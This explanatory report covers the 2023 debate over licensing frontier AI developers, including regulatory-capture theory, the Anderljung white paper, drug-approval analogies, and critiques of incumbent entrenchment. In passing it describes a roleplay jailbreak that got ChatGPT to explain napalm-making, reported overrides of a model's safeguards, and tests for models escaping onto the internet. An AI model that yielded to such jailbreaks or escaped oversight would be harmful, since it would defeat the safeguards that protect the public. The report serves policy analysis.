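# Regulatory capture and distraction critiques of the 2023 frontier AI regulation agenda

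## What was proposed in 2023 and what regulatory capture means

Frontier AI regulation means rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models, not rules for how employers, banks or police forces use AI. The proposals took shape in 2023, mostly in the United States, after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. A frontier AI model is a highly capable general-purpose model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A common example is helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Researchers and company executives asked for safety standards, duties to report to government, and in some cases licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing a model. Some of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or other companies that the rules would bind. Critics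 accused them of regulatory capture, which roughly means shaping public rules to serve private interests.

### The 2023 proposals

The year's first big public appeal was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported more than 1,100 signatories a week later, and the total eventually passed 31,000. For the longer term, the signatories requested new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability for harm, but they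 did not request licences.

The most prominent call for licensing came on 16 May, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In the exchange recorded in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which two or three rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman wanted the government to set up an agency that would license AI projects once their capabilities passed a certain level, and that could revoke those licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet.

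Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence should cover systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with something like the full range of human abilities, and not what models could do in May 2023. He wanted start-ups, open-source projects and independent researchers to keep their room to work, and said "the regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google". He thought a compute threshold (an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule) would be the easiest way to draw the line, and a list of capabilities more accurate. When pressed for examples, he offered the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and to help create new biological agents. He also told Senator Cory Booker that only a small number of companies would be able to train the most advanced models, and that this had benefits as well as dangers, since there would be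 fewer of them to watch. That remark was very useful to opponents of licensing, though he added that there had to be enough companies for consumers to have a choice.

Witnesses and senators at the hearing had already raised most of the later objections. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, supported an agency and wanted a safety review before mass release, like the one for drugs. But when Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Marcus named regulatory capture. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and proposed letting injured people sue instead. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself, and worried about delay in dealing with "real risks right now". The law firm Pillsbury counted other senators, including Richard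 Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Welch and Booker, as supporters of a federal AI agency.

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other risks on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but Meta's leaders did not. The statement proposes no policy. The surrounding text, which few readers of the statement reach, calls it "crucial" to address the harms that people around the world already feel from AI.

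In July, 24 researchers made a more detailed proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors came from think tanks, universities, a law firm and several AI companies. They argued that frontier models needed their own rules because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, resist safeguards and spread fast. Their definition covers models that *could* have such capabilities, since many of the precautions have to be taken before anyone knows whether a model has them. As a first approximation, they suggested identifying these models by the amount of computation used in training, and mentioned 10<sup>26</sup> operations, perhaps more than any developer had used by then. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise to write into a regulation.

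The design has three building blocks. The first is a process for setting safety standards. Developers would try out practices with academics and civil society, the good ones would become national and international standards, and governments could eventually make them compulsory. The paper's initial set includes risk assessments before release, scrutiny by outside experts, release decisions based on the assessed risk, and monitoring after release. The second building block gives regulators the information they need to govern, through disclosure by companies (voluntary or compulsory), audits, and protection for whistleblowers. The third is mechanisms to make developers comply.

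Anderljung and colleagues arranged those mechanisms in three levels. At the lowest, companies certify themselves against voluntary standards. At the next, a supervisory authority could demand information, inspect sites, publicly name offenders, fine them and in bad cases shut them out of the market. The highest level is licensing, under which a regulator must approve an activity before it begins rather than penalise a breach afterwards. A licence could be required for deployment, as with medicines, which companies may sell only after testing, or for development, as with experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before they fly. A development licence might require protection against theft of the model and a risk assessment before each new training run.

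In the white paper, Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation alone would probably fall short, but they considered licensing warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that requiring licences for the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and they suggested subsidies to keep compliance affordable for small organisations. They also wrote that a regulator that knows much less than the companies it oversees is easy to capture. Their remedies included independent expertise, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, and waiting periods before officials can take jobs in the industry.

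The senators were less cautious. On 8 September, according to Inside Global Tech, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the May hearing, announced a legislative framework. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, described it as the likely basis of a bill. Under the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an independent oversight body would license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants.

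The two senators gave GPT-4, which people were already using, as an example of a model that would need a license, whereas Altman and the white paper had both excluded existing models from licensing. Beyond licensing, the senators proposed a right for individuals to sue, direct prohibitions on harms such as sexual deepfakes of real people, export controls, and a right to human review of decisions made with AI. Hawley had said in May that agencies get captured, but he now backed creating a new one. The framework calls for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff "to mitigate capture and revolving door concerns".

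### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is easy to allege but hard to establish, partly because people use the term loosely. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 conference paper by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines it as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and that industry brought about by influencing policymakers. Under this definition, a bad law that no company wanted is not capture, and neither is a good law that a company lobbied for. A chief executive asking senators for an agency is therefore weak evidence of capture by itself.

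The "public interest" half is harder to pin down. In 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, AI policy experts named 14 different goals for regulating general-purpose AI, including harm prevention, innovation and legal certainty. Two people who rank those goals differently can disagree about whether the same licence is a bad outcome, regardless of who lobbied for it.

Influence, the other half, can be direct or indirect. Direct influence on officials includes advocacy, donations, the prospect of a job, control over what information reaches them, and the prestige of the people who build the technology. Indirect influence goes through the academics, think tanks and journalists that officials listen to.

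The theory of regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there. Stigler attacked the belief that governments regulate solely to correct market failures. He treated regulation as a product like any other, which firms acquire from government because it is worth money to them. Because the state can compel people in ways a firm cannot, an industry with the state on its side can get subsidies, fixed prices, limits on substitute products and, most relevant here, control over the entry of rivals. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, the industry obtains regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

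A licence requirement shows how regulation can limit entry. Suppose every applicant must spend $5 million on tests and paperwork. This adds 5% to the costs of a company with a $100 million training budget and 50% to those of a newcomer with a $10 million budget. The established company is also worse off under the rule until the newcomer gives up. It then has one fewer competitor and can charge more. Customers pay more, but each loses too little to organise against the rule, while the company gains enough to make lobbying for it worthwhile.

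Stigler made his claim only "as a rule" and allowed that regulation may also be "thrust upon" an industry, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018) reprints. ProMarket (2021) goes further, arguing that industries have fought new regulation too often for the theory to explain well how regulation begins, and that the theory is better at explaining what happens afterwards. This limits its use here, because the 2023 debate was about whether to begin regulating.

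Later scholars added an opposite form of capture, in which firms obtain weak rules, weak enforcement or no rules. This report calls it *weakening capture*, and uses *entry-blocking capture* for cases where established firms obtain strict rules that keep rivals out. Wei and colleagues credit the broader model partly to the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who edited a 2013 volume on capture with David Moss. They draw on a 2006 review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó for the point that capture of any kind requires industry influence. They also note that most people in the AI debate have only the entry-blocking kind in mind.

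The two kinds of capture would lead companies to behave differently. If the leading labs (the few companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic) wanted to block entry, they should push for demanding rules and keep pushing once a bill would impose actual costs. If they wanted weak rules, they should welcome regulation in general but work against particular clauses. A company's testimony in favour of an agency is consistent with either aim, and also with a sincere wish for oversight. At the May hearing, Marcus described both kinds at once, saying that Congress might appear to act while "nothing really happens", with the burden serving only to "keep out the little players".

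### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some of those who asked for frontier rules in 2023 had no company to protect, so a theory about self-interested firms seems not to cover them. The economist Bruce Yandle had addressed this kind of case forty years earlier. In his example, as the Independent Institute retells it, American Baptists supported Prohibition and Sunday closing laws because they thought drink was evil. Bootleggers gained from the same laws because they earned more from selling liquor illegally. The two groups did not have to conspire for the bootleggers to benefit from the Baptists' moral case.

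In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the 1983 article that named the theory, Yandle observed that people often want relief *through* regulation rather than from it. He traced this back to the London weavers, who got a rule about cloth into Magna Carta. In a passage quoted by Cafe Hayek (2025), he wrote that industry and labour both want "protection from competition, from technological change", and from losses, and that a carefully built regulation can provide it while citizens believe the regulation serves only them.

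The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied the theory to AI. Its Baptists are AI safety advocates, many of whom it considers "undoubtedly sincere", and its bootleggers are established developers, who would gain from compliance costs that burden smaller firms most. This argument is harder to answer than an accusation of bad faith, because showing that the campaigners are honest doesn't refute it. But it proves less than its users sometimes suppose, since a rule can enrich bootleggers and still be good if the Baptists are right about the danger. The theory also requires that the bootleggers actually back the rule, and the only way to check this is to look at what companies did when legislators presented them with a specific text.

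### The three charges

Critics of the 2023 proposals made three separate charges, often together. The first was that licensing and similar rules would entrench the leading labs by protecting them from competition. Free-market groups such as R Street made this charge, as did legal scholars, investors, and developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Among the legal scholars, Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites Stigler and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Some of the critics had money at stake. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of capture claims that seem to serve the speaker's own business, and their examples include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Clément Delangue of the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

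Critics of corporate influence on research questioned the independence of the people who wrote the proposals. They held that companies facing regulation should not help to draft it, and that the July white paper's advice was compromised, whatever its merits, because company employees had co-written it. This charge concerns indirect influence, through experts, and could be true even if no licensing requirement ever became law.

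The distraction argument came mainly from AI ethics researchers and civil-rights advocates, including Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, whose 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models is the first reference in the pause letter. They argued that talk of human extinction draws attention, money and legislation away from harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and labour abuses. This argument does not depend on regulatory capture, because attention could shift from present harms to distant ones even if no company wanted it to, although several of the critics suspected that some companies did.

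## The proponents' case for regulating and licensing frontier models

Most proposals for AI law in 2023 dealt with particular uses, such as policing or running a power grid. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules were valuable but would miss some of the worst risks from frontier models. A user whom no regulator was watching could cause harm through an ability the developer did not know the model had. They therefore wanted rules to apply while a company is building a model and before its release. In the July white paper, they based this on three problems they called unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation.

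### Why the rules would apply before release

A language model's average error falls smoothly as developers add computation and data, but its ability at a particular task can improve suddenly. The white paper's examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Users also find new abilities after release. In a January 2024 restatement of the case, Anderljung and Korinek noted that GPT-3 had been widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone discovered how much it helped to ask the model to think step by step. A company that tests too little could release a dangerous capability without knowing it. The proponents therefore wanted thorough testing before release and lighter tests afterwards, perhaps every three months.

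Researchers dispute whether the jumps are real. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that they often come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model must get all ten digits of an answer right, raising its accuracy on each digit from 80% to 98% raises its share of fully correct answers from about 11% to about 82%. The jump disappears if the examiner gives credit for each digit, so a developer who tracks that smoother measure may be able to predict a capability before it appears. This only partly weakens the case for testing, because many dangerous tasks are also all-or-nothing. For example, a recipe for a pathogen usually fails if one step is wrong.

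A harder problem is that the argument partly undermines its own remedy. If users find abilities that the developer's tests missed, a regulator who reads those tests before release will miss them too. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei saying that a company has to deploy a model "to a million people" to discover some of what it can do. They answer that developers should keep monitoring a model and be able to withdraw it quickly. That can work for a model on the company's own servers, but not for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies.

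Deployment safety is the problem of stopping a released model from doing harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find ways around the refusals. In April 2023, one user got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play their late grandmother telling a bedtime story. Developers often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one, because a marketing team and a propagandist may ask for the same paragraph.

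The white paper proposes making release depend on the assessed risk. Developers could release a model without special restrictions if it posed no severe risks. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer might monitor the model closely for a year or so. A model that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them would need safeguards, such as identity checks on users. If a model could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it.

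Proliferation makes mistakes hard to reverse. The most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the trained parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. DeepMind had a model that outperformed GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it. Anderljung and colleagues accept that some of their examples were harmless or even beneficial, so the examples are evidence that capabilities spread quickly, not that the spread is dangerous. Thieves can also take a model before its release, a major reason the white paper covers development as well as deployment.

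Hawley had suggested letting injured people sue instead. The proponents accept liability as a supplement, but the white paper is meant for harms so serious that "ex post remedies will be insufficient". Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give an economic reason in *From Principles to Rules*, which is that the damage could exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion releases a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. But the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected bill is only $10 million, and the threat of lawsuits gives it no reason to spend more than that to remove the risk.

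This argument holds only if catastrophes of that size are possible. Liability already gives a company an incentive to prevent harms that it can afford to pay for and that courts can trace to it. Compulsory insurance, which Schuett and colleagues list alongside licences, could strengthen that incentive for larger harms, if insurers were willing to cover them.

### When a licence would be justified

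The white paper reserved licences for cases where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and lighter rules looked inadequate, so the models of 2023 would not have needed them. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted governments to invest first in safety standards, methods for testing models and expert staff, because hasty rules could entrench poor practices or burden the safety research they were supposed to encourage.

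They did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it, so a supporter and an opponent of licensing could both accept the conditions and still disagree about whether each model met them.

The white paper suggests protecting smaller developers partly by subsidizing their compliance costs and partly through a blanket exemption below a compute threshold, such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company that can afford that much computation can probably afford to comply. But better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same computation each year, so the paper considers lowering the threshold over time. Each reduction would extend the rules to developers with less money.

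Gregory Smith, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, described a possible US licensing regime with up to three licences in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024). Microsoft would need one for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. To keep its licences, OpenAI would have to protect the model from theft, test it at intervals during training and watch for misuse after release. Smith favours licences over liability for the familiar reason that severe harm calls for action beforehand.

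Smith considered three options for the licensing body: the Commerce Department, which was about to start collecting reports on frontier models; the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets; and a new agency. He acknowledged that the science of testing models was "very much in its infancy", although a licence to release a model would depend on those tests. He also warned that overbroad rules could "lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies".

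Any such law would also have to survive a court challenge. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that it would, even if the First Amendment protects language models, because a licensing procedure gives aggrieved developers enough legal safeguards. That may be optimistic, since US courts are usually hostile to rules that make people get permission before they speak.

### The risks the white paper concedes

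Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their own regime could concentrate power in the licensed companies, slow useful innovation, give governments a power they might abuse, and invite capture. Critics have raised all four objections to licensing, so the quality of the proposed remedies matters.

To counter market concentration, the white paper proposes that governments act on abuses of market dominance and support wide access to models with low risks and high benefits. Such access helps people who want to use AI but does little for a company that wants to compete at the frontier. Six months later, Anderljung and Korinek conceded that the market "may become more concentrated" and suggested using antitrust law and subsidies for smaller players, for example through the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power. These tools exist, but Anderljung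 and Korinek gave no figure for the subsidies, and they expected a frontier model to soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power alone.

The authors offer little remedy for harm to innovation, but they tentatively predict that smaller companies could build applications on the regulated models with more confidence, because the rules would cover few models and deal with risks at the source. They mostly ask questions about the abuse of state power, such as where the authority should sit and what checks it needs. A government could punish a company it dislikes by refusing it a licence, and the white paper has no worked-out answer to this.

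The paper discusses regulatory capture most fully. Besides measures such as independent expertise and waiting periods, it suggests rotating officials between roles and regularly reassessing the rules. It also calls for detailed input from academia and civil society before any government starts to implement its proposals. These measures are familiar, and a legislature could write most of them into law. Expertise is harder to secure, because a regulator that wants to know as much as the companies has to hire people the companies also want. Schuett and colleagues observe that frontier developers can pay much higher salaries than other research institutions.

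### The comparison with drug approval

Proponents of licensing often point to medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who co-edited the 2013 volume on capture and has written extensively on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and his Harvard colleague Carson Ezell examine the comparison with drug regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. With a new drug, the FDA follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, then reads a massive dossier and allows or refuses the sale.

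Testing and the veto strengthen each other. A firm can't sell its product unless it tests the way the regulator wants, and it tests more than it would by choice because the regulator usually sets a higher bar. Drug companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge their next product, because their newest products are more profitable than older ones. AI companies would be in a similar position, since they also depend on a stream of new models.

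The comparison with drug approval works best for finding the companies, because only a few train frontier models and training takes so much computing power that a regulator could detect it through the data centres. It works much less well for the product. A drug is a fixed molecule, but a customer can train a model further or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product that needs its own approval. An unreleased model can also be copied by thieves, whereas a drug that fails its trials poses little danger while it stays on the shelf. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should therefore need approval before a large training run.

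Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. They have decades of data on liver damage, and trials large enough to estimate how often a drug causes it. Nobody has comparable data on catastrophic risks from AI, and some possible harms may be ones nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, with financial stress tests. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of well-defined risks, together with the difficulty of enforcing strict testing, the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI.

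Even the FDA has trouble with follow-up after it approves a drug. Companies committed to 85 further studies of the drugs it approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. This is a bad sign for the white paper's proposal, which relies on monitoring models after release to catch what the first tests miss.

Drug approval also took most of a century to develop. The 1906 law let the US government inspect and remove drugs only once they were on the market. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies had to prove effectiveness only from 1962. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulators could learn similarly from lighter rules, such as reporting duties, and they don't treat the obstacles as permanent. They admit that learning this way is risky if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. The drug precedent is more encouraging about the white paper's worry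 that companies would move to countries with looser rules, since European regulators started out laxer than the FDA and became stricter over time.

Carpenter and Ezell say little directly about capture, but they suggest that approval regulation may be feasible only in an industry with a few large firms, because a regulator can't keep track of too many. If they are right, licensing would work best in the kind of market its critics fear it would create. The agency would then have its own reason to prefer few licence-holders, even if no company asked it to limit the number.

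They also note that a firm with a good reputation at the agency has a better chance of approval and a shorter expected wait. A newcomer has no such reputation. Carpenter's 2004 article "Protection without Capture" had argued that an approval agency can end up protecting some producers without being captured by them. Wei and colleagues' definition would not count this as capture, because this protection requires no industry influence, but the effect on a start-up waiting for its licence would be almost the same. Waiting periods and rotation for officials would not prevent it.

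### How the proposal changed after 2023

The white paper left open the details of the safety standards. Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote it, took up this problem with three others in *From Principles to Rules*. They distinguished rules, such as a speed limit, from principles, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Because safety practices were immature and regulators lacked expertise, they recommended that governments begin mostly with principles, for example that developers must reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators would watch closely how companies complied, build their own expertise, and write more specific rules as good practices emerged.

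A developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in the companies' offices. In the chapter, Schuett and colleagues list licences as one of several possible measures and take no position on which is best.

The weakness of this approach is that companies would interpret the principles themselves, and the chapter assumes that their incentives are not aligned with the public interest. Schuett and colleagues admit that this could favour either principles or rules, because companies might stretch a principle or exploit loopholes in a rule. Firms could easily use capture to weaken a vague duty that they interpret themselves, especially when the agency checking them knows less than they do. Schuett and colleagues propose close oversight as protection, but on capture itself they say little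 more than that regulators should be aware of the concern and build in-house expertise.

They also assume that frontier developers can cope with uncertain rules because these are a handful of companies with millions of customers and billions of dollars in market value. That describes OpenAI and Google DeepMind better than it describes a new competitor. Their proposed sequence also doesn't match their own example of US nuclear regulation, which began with detailed rules and later moved towards principles.

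Anderljung has kept to this approach. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposed a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the most advanced AI development in Britain. Other proponents still see prior approval as a possible later stage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) set out a sequence in which companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments before starting them, and eventually might need permission, as they do for rocket launches.

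The comparison with aircraft has also lasted. Open Magazine's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that frontier models should undergo technical testing and auditing, and that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they fall short. By mid-2026 the US government was already restricting some releases. Rinehart's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) calls the result "an ad hoc licensing regime", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a nominally voluntary testing programme that had become compulsory approval in practice. The white paper had called for standards and expert staff to be in place before anyone had the power to refuse approval.

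## The charge that licensing would entrench the leading labs

The July white paper conceded that licensing might concentrate the market in a few companies. Its critics thought this would be the main effect, and they described at least three ways it could happen. A licensing board could reject or delay newcomers. Large companies could easily absorb compliance costs that would ruin small ones. Licensed companies could keep complete models for their own use and give everyone else a restricted service. A law can prevent one of these and still allow another. Subsidies for small developers, for example, could help with compliance costs but wouldn't stop a board from rejecting or delaying their applications.

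### Permission to enter

The economist Joshua Gans set out the simplest version of the charge the day after Altman's Senate testimony. A start-up usually begins small, raises money on the promise of growth and expands if its product works. Under a licensing rule, its investors also have to ask whether it will get a licence, how long that will take, and whether established companies shaped the criteria to suit themselves. Some will decide not to invest. Gans thought even a long public discussion of licensing could deter investors. Antitrust law would not help, because the government would have created the barrier.

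A start-up that succeeds anyway can apply for a licence or sell itself to a company that has one. Suppose its model would earn $500 million once on sale, and that applying costs $50 million with a 60% chance of success. The start-up can then expect to make $250 million by applying. A licence-holder that could sell the model at once would make $500 million from it, so both sides gain from any price in between. Gans expected such prices to favour OpenAI. He compared the result to biotechnology, where FDA approval has given large pharmaceutical companies an advantage over start-ups.

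Gans's worry applies more to a regime that licenses companies, as Hawley and Blumenthal's framework would have done, than to one that approves models one at a time. A licensed company that buys a start-up can release the start-up's model without waiting for approval. If every new model needs its own approval, as every new drug does, the buyer has to apply too, and can offer the start-up only its experience and good reputation with the agency.

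The AI researcher Jeremy Howard's essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) began as a critical review of the white paper. Howard was more worried about the board itself. A newcomer would need its permission to build anything as good as the best existing models, so the board would decide who got the most powerful technology in the world. Howard thought this would make it "potentially the most powerful group in the world" and a very attractive target for capture.

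Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017. The agency oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he recalled that broadcasting licences originally came with expectations about competition, fairness and diversity of voices. Licensees profited from their protected position and used the money to gain political influence, and over time the industry got those expectations weakened or removed. Broadcasters thus benefited from both kinds of capture, because the licences kept rivals out and came to demand less of those who held them.

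Wheeler's experience is valuable, but spectrum licensing is an imperfect comparison for AI. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same town, so licensing one means excluding the other, but an AI agency could license every applicant that passed its tests. The weakening of licence conditions over time is more applicable to AI, since it requires only a profitable licence and an industry with time to lobby.

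In 2026 the United States tried something close to requiring permission to enter the market, without a licensing law. An executive order of 2 June stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, according to the Center for American Progress, the Commerce Department applied export controls that temporarily ended public access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the government cited claims that users could override Fable's safeguards and generate cybersecurity threats. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected the White House to decide case by case which of the strongest models companies could release, to whom and when.

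The company that lost access to its customers was a leading lab, so official discretion doesn't always protect incumbents. The Cato Institute (2026) argued that approval before release would probably punish companies that are out of political favour. A newcomer has reason to fear that too, and it has fewer lawyers. It may also struggle to learn the rules, and it can't design a model to meet them until it does. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that by mid-October the government had still not published its framework, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered or who was allowed to see it.

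### The cost of complying

How much a licence's fixed cost hurts a newcomer depends on what the licence demands. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) use medicines as a warning, citing a study of 63 new drugs and biological products in which the median cost of bringing one to market was $1.141 billion. That figure overstates the cost of approval because it includes research that the companies would have done anyway. Even so, a tenth of it would exceed the roughly $100 million that Howard gives as the possible cost of training GPT-4.

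Waiting for approval would also cost developers money. The FDA's median review time was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months, though Guha and colleagues note that the agency may have saved some of that time by accepting weaker evidence. AI models become outdated much faster than drugs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. A model that spent ten months in review would be well out of date when it was released. The leading labs would have to wait as well, but they could sell older, approved models in the meantime.

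Developers also update their models constantly, and if many updates need fresh approval, the repeated applications favour companies with permanent compliance departments. The FDA has begun to let manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get some future updates approved in advance. But Guha and colleagues doubt that the agency's approach and timelines would suit frontier models, which have far more uses than a medical device.

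The white paper's compute threshold would spare small developers these costs if it remained effective. Guha and colleagues doubt that it would, because small models keep catching up with larger ones. Companies can also design around a threshold. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia made slower ones just below the limit.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a different exemption in July 2023. Their bill would have required a licence only from dominant platforms, including those offering generative AI, with dominance measured by monthly users and sales. This would probably not protect incumbents from newcomers, since the newcomers would be exempt. But, as Guha and colleagues point out, OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT. A small company with a powerful model could therefore escape the bill, which would leave a serious gap in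 safety.

Guha and colleagues also draw on research on occupational licensing. One study associated lobbying by doctors' groups with a higher chance that a state would license health occupations, which fits capture theory. Other studies found that service improved when states licensed health occupations previously open to anyone. This research gives some support to both sides, but occupations with thousands of practitioners are only loosely comparable to an industry with a handful of frontier developers.

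### Who keeps the full model

Howard's central argument would apply even if the licence were free and the board were fair. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never help someone do harm. A regulator who insists on that guarantee can't let the public have the model itself, only a restricted service like ChatGPT, where the company controls what the model will do. People inside the company still have the complete model and can retrain it, study its internal workings and use it without the restrictions.

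Howard expected this advantage to grow, because better models help researchers build better models. Outsiders would then have a strong reason to steal a model, bribe someone with access, or pay to train their own. The public would have only the restricted service, while a few companies, governments and criminals had the full models. He thought some of these groups could become more powerful than any state.

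He said that if progress in AI levelled off, the white paper's rules would be unnecessary and might lead to some capture, which he thought society could live with. He objected mainly to having those rules if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. The proponents were most concerned about the same scenario, so they can't dismiss him as complacent about AI.

The argument is weaker where it blames licensing for the inequality. OpenAI kept GPT-4 behind an interface when no law required it to. In June 2026, RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* described the labs as setting the terms of access themselves, on an ad hoc basis. Companies restrict access for their own commercial and safety reasons, and they would continue to do so if no licence were required.

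Licensing could remove open-weight models as an alternative to closed ones. An open-weight developer can't promise that a model will stay safe, because anyone who downloads it can train the safeguards away. The white paper suggested that developers might avoid open release of potentially dangerous capabilities until they could show that it was safe, and Howard thought open models could never offer the guarantees that closed ones could. According to Mozilla's figures, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. If governments had blocked open-weight frontier models under such a standard, they would have removed the only four of those eight whose weights outsiders could download.

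Whether that would be a loss depends on what the models can do. Howard argues for openness because most people aren't malicious, and because many defenders with powerful tools will find and fix problems faster than a few employees of one company. His argument is more convincing for software, where a defender can repair a flaw within days of finding it, than for a new pathogen, where a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute.

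### Regulating uses instead

Howard proposed instead to "regulate usage, not development". Rules would apply when someone built a model into a working system, especially in a high-risk field such as medicine, and whoever misused a model would be liable. Anyone who connected an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and the riskiest connections would need safety checks and audits in advance. Governments would also secure the infrastructure itself, such as benchtop DNA printers that could make dangerous pathogens. Howard thought securing the printers would be a much smaller job than restricting the world's computers.

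Guha and colleagues make a similar argument about what they call regulatory mismatch, where a rule controls something other than the source of the harm. Their example is a 2023 exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, and suggested that controls on laboratories and raw materials might therefore achieve more than controls on models.

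That comparison is dated, since it concerned the chatbots of 2023. It also measured only what information people could find, not whether a model could help them carry out the work. Some dangers also don't require a laboratory that regulators could inspect. According to HSF Kramer, Mythos reportedly found ways to exploit widely used IT systems that human researchers had missed for decades. An attacker with a model like that needs only a computer and an internet connection, so a regulator that oversees how AI is used could control little except how quickly everyone else fixes their software.

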